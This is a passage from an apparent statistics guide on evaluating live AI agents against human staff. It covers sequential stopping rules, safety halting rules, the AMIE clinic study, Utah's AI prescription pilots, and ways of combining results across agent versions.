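The team should still calculate the overall average from one pooled sequence. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares this with averaging the intervals of separate groups, each with an equal share of the allowance. With J groups of equal size, averaging makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide as the pooled one. For two versions with equal numbers of sessions, it would be about 1.5 times as wide. Separate sequences are worth having when someone needs results for individual versions,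 as the buyer of an agent usually does.

### Why early success is exaggerated

A valid stopping rule limits false positives, but it doesn't make the estimated effect accurate. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (2009), the protocol for a review of such trials, explains that these rules tend to stop a trial when chance has pushed the estimated effect too high.

Suppose the support agent's true lead is 5 points. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries, about one run in ten will stop in the agent's favour at the second look. Stopping there requires a measured lead of at least 8.3 points. The average measured lead in those runs will be about 9.5 points, nearly double the true lead.

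Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials based on real ones that had ended early. About 47,000 crossed the boundary for stopping early at their single interim look, and 89 percent of these overestimated the benefit. The true reduction in risk was typically about two thirds of the observed reduction. The results closely matched those of a comparison between 91 real trials that stopped early and similar trials that didn't.

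Using a stricter threshold, a z-score of 3 instead of 2, reduced the typical overestimate only from 15.7 to 14.5 percentage points. The number of outcome events, such as strokes, mattered much more, and Liu and Garrison suggest waiting for at least 250. The support agent would take about six weeks to reach 250 failures across both groups. The 250 threshold rests on assumptions about how well heart drugs usually work, so it is only a rough guide for agents.

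The estimate in the middle of a confidence sequence's interval also tends to be too high when the team stops, although the interval itself remains valid. The team should therefore base its decision on the whole interval. It can also keep the control group for another four weeks after the agent crosses the boundary and estimate the lead using only the sessions from those weeks. That estimate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, but it wouldn't be biased by the decision to stop.

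Another option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not the agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* recommends this for describing how well a model performs. Since a lucky streak doesn't end the run, the estimate is much less likely to be inflated.

### Stopping when success is out of reach

Teams also need a rule for when to abandon a run. *Futility* means the run is very unlikely to show what it was designed to show. Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, distinguishes this from *curtailment*, where a significant result has become impossible.

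Suppose the company hoped for a lead of 5 points, but halfway through the run the agent is 15 successes behind the staff. To finish 40 ahead, it must gain 55 successes on the staff over the remaining 600 sessions per group. Even if its true lead is 5 points, the expected gain is only 30, with a standard deviation of about 14. The chance of finishing 40 ahead is about 4 percent, and most teams would stop. If the agent were level with the staff at the halfway point, the chance would be about 24 percent, which might justify continuing.

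This calculation assumes the original hope was right. If the team instead assumes the current trend will continue, an agent that is level halfway through has only a 0.2 percent chance. The protocol should specify which assumption the team will use, because the two can lead to opposite decisions.

*Alternatives to the standard Fleming, Harrington, and O'Brien futility boundary* describes a popular rule in which researchers test the hoped-for effect directly and stop if the data contradict it at a fixed p-value, often 0.005. Under this rule, the support agent's evaluation would stop at the halfway point if the agent trailed the staff by about 1 point or more.

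Futility rules can be *binding* or *nonbinding*, and statistics packages such as Stata offer both. Under a binding rule, the team must stop when an agent falls far behind, so the agent cannot recover by luck. This allows slightly lower thresholds for success, but the false-positive rate will exceed 5 percent if the team ignores the rule. A nonbinding rule leaves the thresholds unchanged, so the team can override it without pushing the false-positive rate above 5 percent. It is the better choice for most companies, because a manager may well insist on continuing.

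Stopping for futility also biases results, because some of the stopped runs will have been unlucky. The conclusion applies only to the version tested. If a promising new version is ready, the company can start a new run with it, but if its sessions were added to the old total, the new version would start 15 successes behind.

### Choosing a method for a live agent

The choice depends mainly on whether the team can keep the agent fixed and knows when the run will end. If both are true, as in the Javo trial, few methods will do better than a spending function modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries. The support team would need a final lead of only about 3.3 points, and an outside analyst could carry out the few looks at the results.

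If the agent doesn't change during the run but the team wants to monitor it continuously, a confidence horizon is a reasonable compromise. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found that group-sequential methods are more likely to detect a real effect by the end of the run, while confidence horizons detect effects sooner on average. Early detection matters most when the new version may be harming users, although stopping for safety needs a separate rule.

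Confidence sequences suit a run with an uncertain end or several expected versions. The team can start a new sequence for each version without redesigning the rest of the run or knowing how long that version will last. The drawback is a wider margin of error, which affects small services most. With 100 sessions a week per group, a version that lasts four weeks gets a margin of around 9 points, so the team can detect only very large differences.

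None of these methods saves much time when the difference is small. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluations cheaper, notes that the savings from stopping early depend on how hard the comparison is. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries, a run in which a support agent has a true lead of 12 points would cross the boundary by the second look more than 90 percent of the time. If the true lead were 3 points, the run would usually take the full twelve weeks and would still miss the difference more than half the time.

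## Halting a run for safety and restarting it

A company can end a run early because its question has been answered or can't be answered. It may also have to suspend a run because the agent is harming people, without waiting for the next scheduled look at the results. A *halting rule*, written into the protocol before the run, sets the conditions for suspending the agent. Teams can accept a higher chance of a false alarm for this rule than the usual 5 percent, because a needless halt loses a few days of data, while a missed one exposes more customers to harm.

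### One grave event or too many errors

Some events should halt the agent the first time they happen. For a support agent, these might include revealing a customer's address or sending a refund to a stranger's account. One leak in 100 sessions is poor evidence of how often leaks occur, but it shows that the agent can leak addresses, and the company doesn't yet know why. The protocol has to describe each event clearly enough for an employee on the night shift to recognise it from a single transcript. That employee must be free to switch the agent off without asking a manager. An urgent fix may follow within hours, but the halt shouldn't wait for it.

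Human staff also make lesser errors, such as refunding the wrong amount. If the agent makes them in 1 percent of sessions, a rule that halts at the first one has a 63 percent chance of stopping the run within 100 sessions. For these errors the team needs a rule based on their rate, such as halting at the third serious error within 50 sessions.

The protocol also has to define what a halt involves. The team might switch the agent off, return to an earlier version, or have a person approve each action before it takes effect. The protocol must cover sessions in progress too. If an agent has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping it would leave the customer without a flight, so a member of staff should take over.

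### A clinic study with a doctor watching every conversation

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested rules of the single-event kind. They studied AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched each conversation live through a video call with screen sharing, and had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

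- The doctor had an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else.
- The interaction caused the patient significant emotional distress.
- The doctor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The study paused as planned after a pilot of ten patients while hospital staff read the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working. They then resumed recruitment without changing the protocol.

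The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke to patients on three occasions: once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A team should log such remarks as near misses, because they happen more often than stops and may reveal a problem sooner.

The result applies to AMIE under supervision. A doctor also spoke to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and no participant had to be sent to emergency care, so AMIE's handling of real emergencies remains untested.

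### What a clean record can rule out

Zero stops in 100 conversations doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a stop were needed in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 100 conversations, p is 3 percent, so with 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as one stop in every 33 conversations. This assumes that the conversations are independent, the rate is constant and the supervisors would have noticed every reason to stop.

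The rate may not have been constant, because the model changed. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow, so Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. But with no stops in 50 conversations on each model, the upper limit on each model's rate is still 5.8 percent. A second planned pause, after the first ten conversations with Flash, would have given the new model the same check as the old one. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's summary for a wider audience, reports the zero stops but does not mention the change of model.

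| Sessions without a serious event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Suppose a team records 250 clean sessions, updates its agent, and then records 40 more clean sessions. The first 250 sessions put an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the old version's incident rate, but the new version's rate could be as high as 7.2 percent. The team can claim a lower figure for the new version only by assuming that the update did not raise the rate.

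The count should also include every session that began. In the AMIE study, 114 patients started a conversation, and recruitment was to end once 100 had finished. A team that used such a target and counted only finished sessions would leave out those that a supervisor stopped.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Live supervision of every session is expensive, so companies usually want to reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for up to a year at a time so that companies can test AI products. Four of its pilots, including those of Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health, allow AI to handle prescriptions with a doctor's review that becomes less strict in stages.

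Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 common medicines. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. Legion Health's system renews only psychiatric medicines, and the Office has published its main conditions. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions, for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah approved it in October 2026. Its conditions are in the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

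| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | One doctor, for the first 250 patients | One doctor, for the first 250 requests | Two doctors, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Score needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% agreement with doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Next stage | Doctors review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, with over 99% agreement required | Doctors review prescriptions weekly |
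| Final stage | Monthly review of 5–10% | Monthly random sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

Nolla's conditions include both a rate and single events. A *hard stop* is a rule that blocks the AI or makes it hand the patient to a doctor, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18. One missed hard stop keeps the pilot in its first stage. After a severe adverse event, the AI immediately loses its autonomy, doctors go back to reviewing every prescription, and Nolla must report the event within 24 hours. This halt is well designed because patients still get their medicine while someone investigates. The published conditions don't specify what would end the pause.

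"No missed hard stops" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because most patients never trigger one. If the AI should have blocked only 30 patients in 300 cases, a perfect record shows only that it misses fewer than about 10 percent of such patients.

The Doctronic agreement is looser. It lists measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Doctronic must send monthly reports that include complaints, the numbers of approvals and refusals, and agreement rates. It must also report any harm it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for this. The state can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason, and could presumably order a pause as an extra safeguard. But the agreement doesn't specify an event or error rate that would trigger a pause, or the conditions for restarting.

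It also has no clause about changing the model. Changes to Doctronic's safety protocol need written approval, but the protocol provides for "continuous improvement" of the system, so an update might not count as a change to it. Nothing requires Doctronic to tell the state about a new model, retest it or restart the count of 250 patients.

This gap matters because the company has reasons to change the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. The doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If Doctronic did this and the AI began approving exactly those cases, about one in nine approvals would be of a kind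 it had previously sent to a doctor, and the clean record on earlier approvals would provide no evidence about them.

The state did tighten the count in another way during the pilot. Originally, the whole pilot was to advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. This is sound because a group with only ten of the first 250 prescriptions could have had a 26 percent error rate without showing any errors. The same reasoning applies to each version of the AI.

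### The call to suspend Doctronic

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because it requires checking for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

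The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the officials in charge said the pilot was still in its first stage, so a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI asks about side effects and interactions and can't prescribe controlled substances or change a treatment.

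The state's main argument is strong on immediate danger, because a doctor who reviews each renewal can catch many errors before they reach a patient. But the reviewer works largely from what the AI has asked, and can't easily notice a question it failed to ask. The argument also stops applying in the pilot's second stage, where the board's objection is strongest.

Neither side cited an injured patient or an error rate. Around that time, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page with updates on the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It rated the known disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The board would probably have objected anyway, because it disputed whether the pilot should have started. But with a halting rule in the agreement, both sides could have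 checked whether the results met it.

The required rate of agreement is hard to set. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of Doctronic's recommended renewals, and that at least one of two reviewers agreed in 97 percent of cases. Both rates are below the 98 percent required of Legion. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Even a good system would fail if the required rate were higher than the doctors' own rate of agreement. When deciding whether to halt a run, it is better to count disagreements that could have hurt the patient.

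### Who decides

In Utah, the office that approved the pilot also decided whether to suspend it, and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the early data. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and set up a joint working group with the board.

Large drug trials separate these roles with an *independent data monitoring committee*, a small group of outside experts who see the results by arm during the trial. Under FDA's 2006 guidance, members should have relevant medical and statistical expertise and no serious conflicts of interest. A written charter should set out when they meet, what data they see and which statistical rules they use. The company and its investigators generally shouldn't see the interim comparison. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the company makes the final decision.

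FDA doesn't expect every trial to have such a committee. It considers one most useful in large trials where patients may die or become seriously ill, and less useful in short trials that would finish before the committee could act.

Agents make that last problem worse. A committee that meets every few months can't halt an agent in time when it serves hundreds of people a day. It makes more sense to let software and duty staff halt the agent, and to require the committee's approval for a restart. For the support agent, a committee of three might be enough, such as a statistician, a privacy specialist and an experienced customer-service manager from another company. They should have access to transcripts as well as totals, because three errors with a common cause call for a different response from three unrelated ones.

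### Setting a rate

A team can calculate how a rate rule will behave before the run starts. Suppose the support agent halts at the third serious error in its first 50 sessions. If its true error rate is 1 percent, the chance of a halt is one minus the chances of zero, one and two errors:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.01² × 0.99⁴⁸ = 0.014

The number 1,225 is how many different pairs of sessions there are among 50. The same calculation for other rates gives the following.

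| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a halt within the first 50 sessions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 89% |

If the company considers a 1 percent error rate acceptable and a 5 percent rate dangerous, the rule rarely halts a good agent but fails to halt a dangerous one more than half the time. Halting at the second error would stop the dangerous agent 72 percent of the time, but would also stop the good one 9 percent of the time. The stricter rule may be the better choice, since failing to stop a dangerous agent usually does more harm than halting a good one.

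The protocol also has to specify which 50 sessions the rule covers. If it covers any 50 consecutive sessions in a run of 1,200, an agent with a 1 percent error rate has many more chances of an unlucky cluster and will halt about 53 percent of the time. Halting only at the fourth error in any 50 sessions reduces this to about 11 percent. An agent with a 5 percent error rate would still have about a four in five chance of halting within 200 sessions.

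These figures assume that someone checks every session promptly. If reviewers see only a tenth of sessions, as in the last stage of the Utah pilots, it takes five weeks to collect 50 reviewed sessions from the support agent. At a 5 percent error rate, the agent would make about 25 serious errors in that time. Harm can take even longer to show up in complaints, so the rule should count the errors that reviewers find, including those they correct before anyone is hurt.

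### Why an update shouldn't reset the count

Resetting the error count after each update can disable the halting rule. Engineers will often argue for a reset on the plausible grounds that the update has fixed the problem, so the old version's errors no longer count. Suppose a run halts at the agent's third serious error, and the agent's true error rate is 5 percent. Over 60 sessions, the chance of a halt is 58 percent if the count is never reset. If the team updates the agent and resets the count every 20 sessions, but the error rate stays at 5 percent, the chance falls to 21 percent. If the team issues a fix and resets the count after every second error, the run will never halt.

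The opposite problem arises with the score a company needs to advance to lighter review. Legion needs over 98 percent agreement with doctors on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate was 97 percent would pass by luck about one time in eight. If the company could start a new set of 250 after each update, three attempts would raise its chance of passing to about one in three. An update can justify a new count for advancement, but the team should report the failed attempts and limit their number.

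Keeping only one long record isn't safe either. If the rule is based on the error rate since the start of the run, hundreds of clean sessions on the old version can make a high error rate on the new one hard to see. Five errors in a new version's first 40 sessions are alarming, but if 250 clean sessions came before them, the overall rate is only 1.7 percent.

The team should therefore keep two counters and halt when either reaches its limit. For the support agent, they might work like this:

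- **The run counter** covers the latest 50 sessions, whatever version handled them, and halts the agent at the fourth serious error. An update doesn't reset it.
- **The version counter** starts at zero with each new version and halts the agent at the third serious error in that version's first 50 sessions.

If the true error rate is 1 percent, the version counter raises the chance of a needless halt by at most 1.4 percentage points per version. With five versions in twelve weeks, the chance of at least one needless halt would be below 20 percent. If a new version had a 10 percent error rate, the counter would give the team an 89 percent chance of stopping it within its first 50 sessions.

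After an update, the run counter will sometimes still include errors that the update fixed, which is unfair to the new version. This is temporary, because old errors drop out after 50 sessions. Events that halt the agent the first time they occur need no counter, and an update never makes them acceptable.

### What to show before restarting

After a halt, the team first has to find the cause and reproduce the failure. One clean replay of the failed session is weak evidence that a fix worked, because an agent may behave differently each time. If the old version leaks the address in 20 percent of replays, the fixed version needs 14 clean replays in a row before chance is an unlikely explanation for the lack of leaks (0.8¹⁴ is about 4 percent). If the old version leaks it in only 5 percent of replays, the fixed version needs 59. The team should also vary the wording of the request, since a fix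 may block one phrasing and miss others.

The tests have to use the exact version that will go live, with a matching fingerprint. If someone edits the prompt afterward, the team has to repeat the tests. The tests should also include the full set of sentinel tasks, because an instruction that prevents leaks may also make the agent refuse ordinary requests.

Returning to an earlier version is often the quickest safe option. Suppose version B caused the halt and version A has run 250 sessions without a serious error. Those sessions put an upper bound of 1.2 percent on A's rate of serious errors, while a repaired B starts with no record. The team can put A back into service once it has checked that A doesn't share the fault and that the vendor hasn't changed A's model.

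The repaired version should restart under closer supervision, with a person approving each consequential action. The team can calculate in advance how long this supervision must last. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, it needs 59 sessions without one, or 93 sessions if one has a serious error. For fewer than 1 percent, it needs 299 sessions without one, which would take the support agent about three weeks. Errors that the supervisor catches still count, because the aim is to learn what the agent would do alone.

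If an investigation clears the agent, for instance by finding that a grader misread a transcript, the same version can resume without this stage. The team should correct the mistaken entry and leave the rest of the count unchanged.

For all other restarts, the counters should go back to zero only after the committee has approved the evidence and recorded its reasons. The protocol should also limit the number of restarts, since each one gives a faulty agent a fresh allowance of errors. For example, a second halt for the same fault could end the run.

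### How the gap enters the analysis

A restart with a repaired version opens a new period, like any other version change. Sessions that the halt cut off count as failures, as they would after an emergency patch.

The team can't judge the repair by comparing error rates before and after it. When the agent halts at its third error within 50 sessions, its measured error rate is at least 6 percent (3 in 50), whatever the true rate. If the true rate is 2 percent and the repair does nothing, errors will still seem to fall by two thirds. This is regression to the mean, which also makes useless prompt rewrites look effective, so the evidence for the repair has to come from replays.

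How the analysis treats customers who arrive during a halt depends on the estimand. Suppose the agent succeeds in 85 percent of sessions and the human staff in 80 percent, and a halt lasts two of the twelve weeks, during which staff serve everyone. If the team wants to estimate how well the agent works when it is running, it leaves out those two weeks and reports a lead of 5 points. If it wants to estimate what customers get from a service that sometimes has to be halted, it still counts customers assigned to the agent during the halt as part of the agent's group. That group's success rate is then 84.2 percent, and the lead is 4.2 points. This calculation requires the company to keep assigning customers at random during the halt.

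Even the second figure can leave out part of the harm. If the extra customers overwhelm the staff, results get worse in both groups, and subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels out the decline they share. The company should therefore report the staff's success rate during the gap separately.

The protocol should also state whether a halt extends the measurement window. If the team decides afterwards, it may add two weeks when the agent is behind and none when it is ahead. The simplest rule is to end the run at a fixed number of sessions, with a final date in case halts take too long. The schedule for interim looks then needs no adjustment, because it depends on the number of sessions collected.

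## Combining results from before and after a change

Updates and halts split an evaluation into pieces, and each piece may be too small to give a conclusive result. In the support agent's twelve-week comparison with human staff, each group handles 100 sessions a week. Version A runs for the first six weeks and leads the staff by 3.2 percentage points. Version B runs for the last six and leads by 4.3. The one-sided p-values, which count only chance results in the agent's favour, are 0.08 and 0.03. Neither is below 0.025, the usual threshold for a one-sided test, but the two leads together are harder to attribute to chance than either one alone.

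### Combination tests

Bauer and Köhne (1994), in *Evaluation of experiments with adaptive interim analyses*, proposed testing each part of a study separately and then combining the two p-values. One way to do this is to convert each p-value to a z-score and add the scores with weights:

z = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

With equal weights, as in *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs*, both weights are 1/√2. The p-values of 0.08 and 0.03 correspond to z-scores of 1.405 and 1.881, so

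z = (1.405 + 1.881) / √2 = 2.32

and the combined p-value is 0.010. Bauer and Köhne used an older rule, Fisher's, which multiplies the p-values. The product here is 0.0024, and a 2.5 percent test requires 0.0038 or less, so the agent passes that test too.

The combined test shows that at least one version beat the staff, but that may not be version B, the one customers now use. *The statistical analysis of a clinical trial* (Lösch and Neuhäuser, 2008) describes a follow-up step. Once the combined test succeeds, the team can credit any period whose own p-value is below the full threshold, which here is 0.025. The two periods had p-values of 0.08 and 0.03, so the company can't credit either version. If B's p-value had been 0.02, the company could have credited B.

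If the company only wants the average lead, comparing the groups within each period is simpler and gives nearly the same evidence, a lead of about 3.75 points (95 percent interval 0.5 to 7). A combination test is more useful when the team sets the length of the second period after seeing results from the first. It also works when the two periods use different graders or outcome measures, because it combines p-values rather than scores.

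The team has to fix the weights in advance, because choosing whichever weights gave the best result would raise the false-positive rate from 2.5 to about 6.2 percent. Fixed weights become inefficient if the periods turn out to have very different lengths. For example, with 300 sessions before the change and 900 after, equal weights make each early session count 1.7 times as much as a late one.

The two p-values also have to be independent, or close to it. In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) state the precise condition that, if there is no real difference, the chance of the second p-value falling below any level must not exceed that level, whatever the first p-value was. Lösch and Neuhäuser can rely on this because each patient belongs to only one phase, but the same support customer can appear both before and after the change.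 If returning customers give the two z-scores a correlation of 0.2, the false-positive rate rises to about 3.7 percent. Randomly reassigning customers on the date of the change largely solves this.

Lösch and Neuhäuser also assume that nobody used each group's results to decide when to make the change. If a team ends the first period just after a lucky week, the p-value for that period will be too small.

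Researchers can build early stopping into the test. *C-REGS 2*, the plan for an observational study comparing treatments, uses Bauer and Köhne's method with a two-sided 5 percent threshold. The researchers stop and declare success if the first p-value is 0.0299 or less, and give up if it is 0.3 or more. Otherwise they continue, and declare success if the product of the two p-values is 0.0087 or less. The false-positive rate would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent if they continued after a first p-value of 0.3 or more. For an agent, one-sided p-values are safer, because combining two-sided ones counts a win in one period and a loss in the other as agreement.

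Lösch and Neuhäuser simulated trials in which results became more variable after an amendment. Combining the separate results from each phase detected real effects more often than naively pooling the data once the variance had grown by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. The gain was at most 7.1 percentage points, and pooling was slightly better when the phases hardly differed. They didn't compare their method with the simpler one of averaging the within-phase differences, so their results aren't evidence against it.

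### Redesigning a run that is already under way

A team that didn't plan to split its run can still use the *conditional error principle*, provided it fixed the original plan before the start. *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (Müller and Schäfer, 2004) showed that researchers can redesign the rest of a trial at any point without raising the false-positive rate. The researchers first calculate the *conditional error*, the chance, given the results so far, that the original plan would have ended in a false positive. They can then use any valid test for the remaining data, as long as its false-positive rate doesn't exceed that chance.

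Say the company planned a single 2.5 percent test at the end of twelve weeks, with a z-score threshold of 1.96. Halfway through, the agent's z-score is 1.405. To reach 1.96 overall, the second half would need a z-score of at least

1.96 × √2 − 1.405 = 1.37

If the agent and the staff were equally good, this would happen 8.6 percent of the time. The company can therefore redesign the second half and test it at a significance level of 0.086. Version B's p-value of 0.03 would be significant at that level.

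| Agent's lead after 600 sessions per group | Level at which the team can test the rest |
|---|---|
| −2 points | 0.01% |
| 0 points | 0.3% |
| 2 points | 2.8% |
| 3.2 points | 8.6% |
| 5 points | 27% |

The 8.6 percent threshold is lenient because the agent did well in the first half. If there were no real difference, most first-half results would lead to a far stricter threshold, and the average threshold across all of them would be 2.5 percent.

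Müller and Schäfer's method lets researchers change the remaining sample size, the number of interim looks, the statistical test or even the outcome measure. Trials sometimes need such changes. *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* describes a heart trial of the drug raloxifene in which researchers broadened the main outcome because fewer patients than expected were having heart attacks or dying of coronary disease.

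A more common use is to choose a new sample size. If the agent's true lead is 4 points, the planned second half has a 64 percent chance of success. Extending it from six weeks to ten raises the chance to about 80 percent. *Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes for Digital Health Applications* (2025) uses the conditional error approach for trials of health software, which typically aim for a chosen chance of success. The company has to fix the new length and the test before it sees any later results.

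The method uses up the whole error allowance, so a team can't collect more sessions and test again after a failed test. Brannath and Fischer show this by rewriting the method in terms of *e-values*, which are scores that can't be negative and average at most 1 if there is no real difference. A team multiplies the scores from successive stages and declares success if the product reaches 1 divided by the allowance, here 1 / 0.025 = 40. The first half of the example gives 0.086 / 0.025 = 3.4. The second gives 1 / 0.086 = 11.6 if the agent passes and zero if it fails, so the product is either 40 or zero. Other e-values grow and shrink gradually, so a team that ends on 20 can collect more sessions later. Brannath and Fischer prove that the two approaches are formally equivalent, but a team that might want to continue should choose gradual e-values from the start.

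### When the change is to the agent itself

Conditional error works best when the study changes but the treatment stays the same. If version B replaces version A halfway through the study, the 8.6 percent allowance comes from A's good results. The test still limits the chance of declaring a success when neither version is better than the staff, but not the chance of wrongly concluding that B is better than the staff.

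If A truly leads the staff by 5 points and B is no better than the staff, the combined test will still succeed in about a third of runs, and in each of those runs a company would be wrong to announce that its current agent, B, had succeeded. To make a claim about B, the company has to test B's sessions alone at the ordinary 2.5 percent level.

*An Adaptive Phase II Trial Design for Dose Selection and Addition* (2026) addresses a similar problem in drug trials that may add a new dose for the second stage. It extends the conditional error approach with *closed testing*, under which researchers can claim that a dose works only if they reject the hypothesis that it doesn't, along with every joint hypothesis that includes that one. For the support agent, B would have to pass both its own test and the combined test with A. This protects against false claims about either version, but bad results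 from the old version can prevent the company from claiming that a good new version works. If A's p-value is 0.9 and B's is 0.01, the combined p-value is about 0.23. A company that will make claims only about the final version can say so in the protocol and test that version alone.

None of these tests estimates the size of the lead. Robertson, Burnett and Choodari-Oskooei (2025), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I*, review ways to calculate intervals for adaptive trials and warn that conventional 95 percent intervals often contain the true effect less than 95 percent of the time. A team that has redesigned its run should ask a statistician for an interval that matches the new design.

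### When the users change instead

Sometimes the agent stays the same but the team changes who can use it. Chow and Shao (2005), in *Inference for clinical trials with some protocol amendments*, model such changes using measured characteristics of the participants. Their example, which Lösch and Neuhäuser describe in more detail, is an asthma trial that first accepted only patients with a forced expiratory volume (a measure of how much air they can blow out) between 1.5 and 2.0. Because few patients enrolled, two amendments raised the upper limit to 2.5 and then 3.0. The trial's main outcome was the change in this volume, so admitting patients with stronger lungs could affect the result even if the drug worked as before.

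Chow and Shao calculate each group's average outcome and average value of a characteristic in each phase. They fit one line to the treatment group's averages and another to the control group's. The gap between the lines at any value of the characteristic estimates the treatment effect at that value.

A support company could use this if it opened the agent to new customers twice and the share of refund requests rose from 20 to 30 and then 40 percent. Say the agent's success rate goes from 84 to 81 to 78 percent and the staff's from 80 to 79 to 78. The lines then give

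lead in points = 8 − 0.2 × (percentage of refund requests)

The agent leads by 4 points with the original customers, and would lead by 3 if refunds made up 25 percent of requests.

With a single amendment, each line has only two points and passes exactly through both. As Lösch and Neuhäuser note, the estimate for the original population is then just the average from the first phase. The model also doesn't help when the agent changes. Unlike refund shares, versions A, B and C don't lie on a scale, so a line through them would assume that every update brings the same improvement.

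### Borrowing from an earlier version at a discount

A new version often has few sessions, and the team may want to supplement them with data from the old one. It can do so at a discount, for example by counting each old session as 0.3 of a session. Statisticians call this a *power prior*. In the three-version example, version B succeeded in 240 of 300 sessions and version C in 60 of 100. Counting B's data at 30 percent gives

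(0.3 × 240 + 60) / (0.3 × 300 + 100) = 132 / 190 = 69.5 percent

C succeeded only 60 percent of the time, so including the borrowed data makes a 20-point regression look about half as large. The combined estimate also looks precise despite being wrong, because a standard interval for 132 successes in 190 sessions runs from about 63 to 76 percent, which excludes C's 60 percent.

| Weight on B's sessions | Estimate for C |
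|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 64.6% |
| 30% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 72.0% |
| 100% | 75.0% |

Even a small weight matters here because B has three times as many sessions as C. At 30 percent, B's 300 sessions count as 90 against C's 100, so the estimate moves 47 percent of the way from C's result to B's. If the true success rates are around 80 percent, borrowing at this weight is more accurate on average than using C's data alone when the versions differ by less than about 7 percentage points, and less accurate when they differ by more.

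The team should therefore test for a conflict between the two versions before it borrows anything. If B and C had the same true success rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/300 + 1/100)) = 0.05

where 0.75 is their overall success rate. The observed difference of 0.20 is four standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. The company should report C on its own.

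A test that finds no conflict is much less informative than one that finds a conflict. With 100 sessions of C, a test at the usual 5 percent threshold would miss a true drop from 80 to 70 percent almost half the time. Raising the threshold to 20 percent reduces this to about a quarter, and a false alarm only means that the team doesn't borrow. Borrowing B's lead over the staff is also safer than borrowing its raw success rate, since harder requests tend to lower both groups' results.

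Borrowing assumes that B and C are similar, so no discount makes it appropriate for testing whether C is worse than B. It makes more sense for a secondary question, such as how the agent handles a rare kind of request that an update is unlikely to have affected. The protocol should specify the discount and the test for conflict, and the team should publish C's own result alongside the adjusted one.

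The company must also decide whether to keep earlier data when it makes a successful version the new control. Suppose it has been testing B and C against the old agent, B wins, and C now has to beat B. *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm* analyses this situation for drug trials. Under its main conditions, keeping the data from before the switch never makes the remaining candidate more likely to succeed, and may make it less likely. B became the control because it was ahead, so its earlier results tend to count against C. But if C is worse than B, discarding the earlier data makes C more likely to win by mistake. Keeping the data is the cautious choice when a bad replacement would do serious harm.

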